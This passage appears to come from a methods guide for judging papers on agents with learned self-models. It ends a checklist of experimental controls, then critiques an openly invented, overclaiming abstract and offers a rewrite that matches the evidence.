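3. How many separately trained agents are in each arm, and do the researchers show all of them? A thousand test episodes from one agent still count as one run.
4. If the paper claims a tie, did the researchers choose the margin beforehand, and does the 90 percent interval lie inside it?
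5. Did they measure self-knowledge separately from the task score?
6. Did they use several well-conditioned random modules whose outputs match the trained module's in mean and variance?
7. Did both arms get the same number of tuning attempts, on seeds outside the final comparison?
8. Does the gain survive when the self-model's loss cannot reach the shared layers?
9. Did both arms pass a competence threshold, set in advance, on the decision that the measure of self-knowledge concerns?
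10. If the paper calls the random arm untrained, did its other layers also stay untrained?

### An abstract that claims too much

The following abstract is invented.

Learned self-knowledge appears to improve perception. Agents with a trained self-model told two faint cues apart on 84 percent of trials, compared with 58 percent for agents with a frozen random module, which has no self-knowledge. Confidence predicted errors in the first group (AUROC 0.81) but was near chance in the second (0.52). When the self-model was switched off after training, accuracy was 82 percent, which was not a significant change (*p* = 0.4, five seeds) and suggests that the agents had absorbed its knowledge.

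The biggest problem is the random arm, whose accuracy of 58 percent on a two-way choice is close to guessing. At that accuracy, even a perfect monitor could reach an AUROC of only 0.64. The limit for the trained arm is 0.90, so the two AUROCs are not comparable. The other layers in the random arm also learned, so the abstract's claim that those agents have no self-knowledge is unsupported.

The 26-point gap in accuracy may be due more to the random module than to the self-model. Without an arm that has no module, a reader can't tell whether the self-model raised accuracy or the random module lowered it. The abstract also doesn't mention output scale, conditioning, tuning or the extra gradient, any of which could explain part of the gap.

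The tie after the lesion is weak evidence too. A *p*-value of 0.4 for a 2-point drop in five agents implies a standard error of about 2.1 points and a 90 percent interval from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 6.5. Even a true drop of zero would not show that the agents had absorbed anything from the self-model. They might never have needed it for this task, or its training loss might have improved the shared layers only as much as training on another target would have.

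A version that the evidence supports is much shorter.

Agents with a self-model told two faint cues apart on 84 percent of trials, and their confidence predicted their errors (AUROC 0.81). Accuracy was 2 points lower with the self-model switched off (90 percent interval for the drop −2.5 to 6.5, five seeds). Agents with a frozen random module were close to guessing, so it remains unknown whether the self-model needed training.
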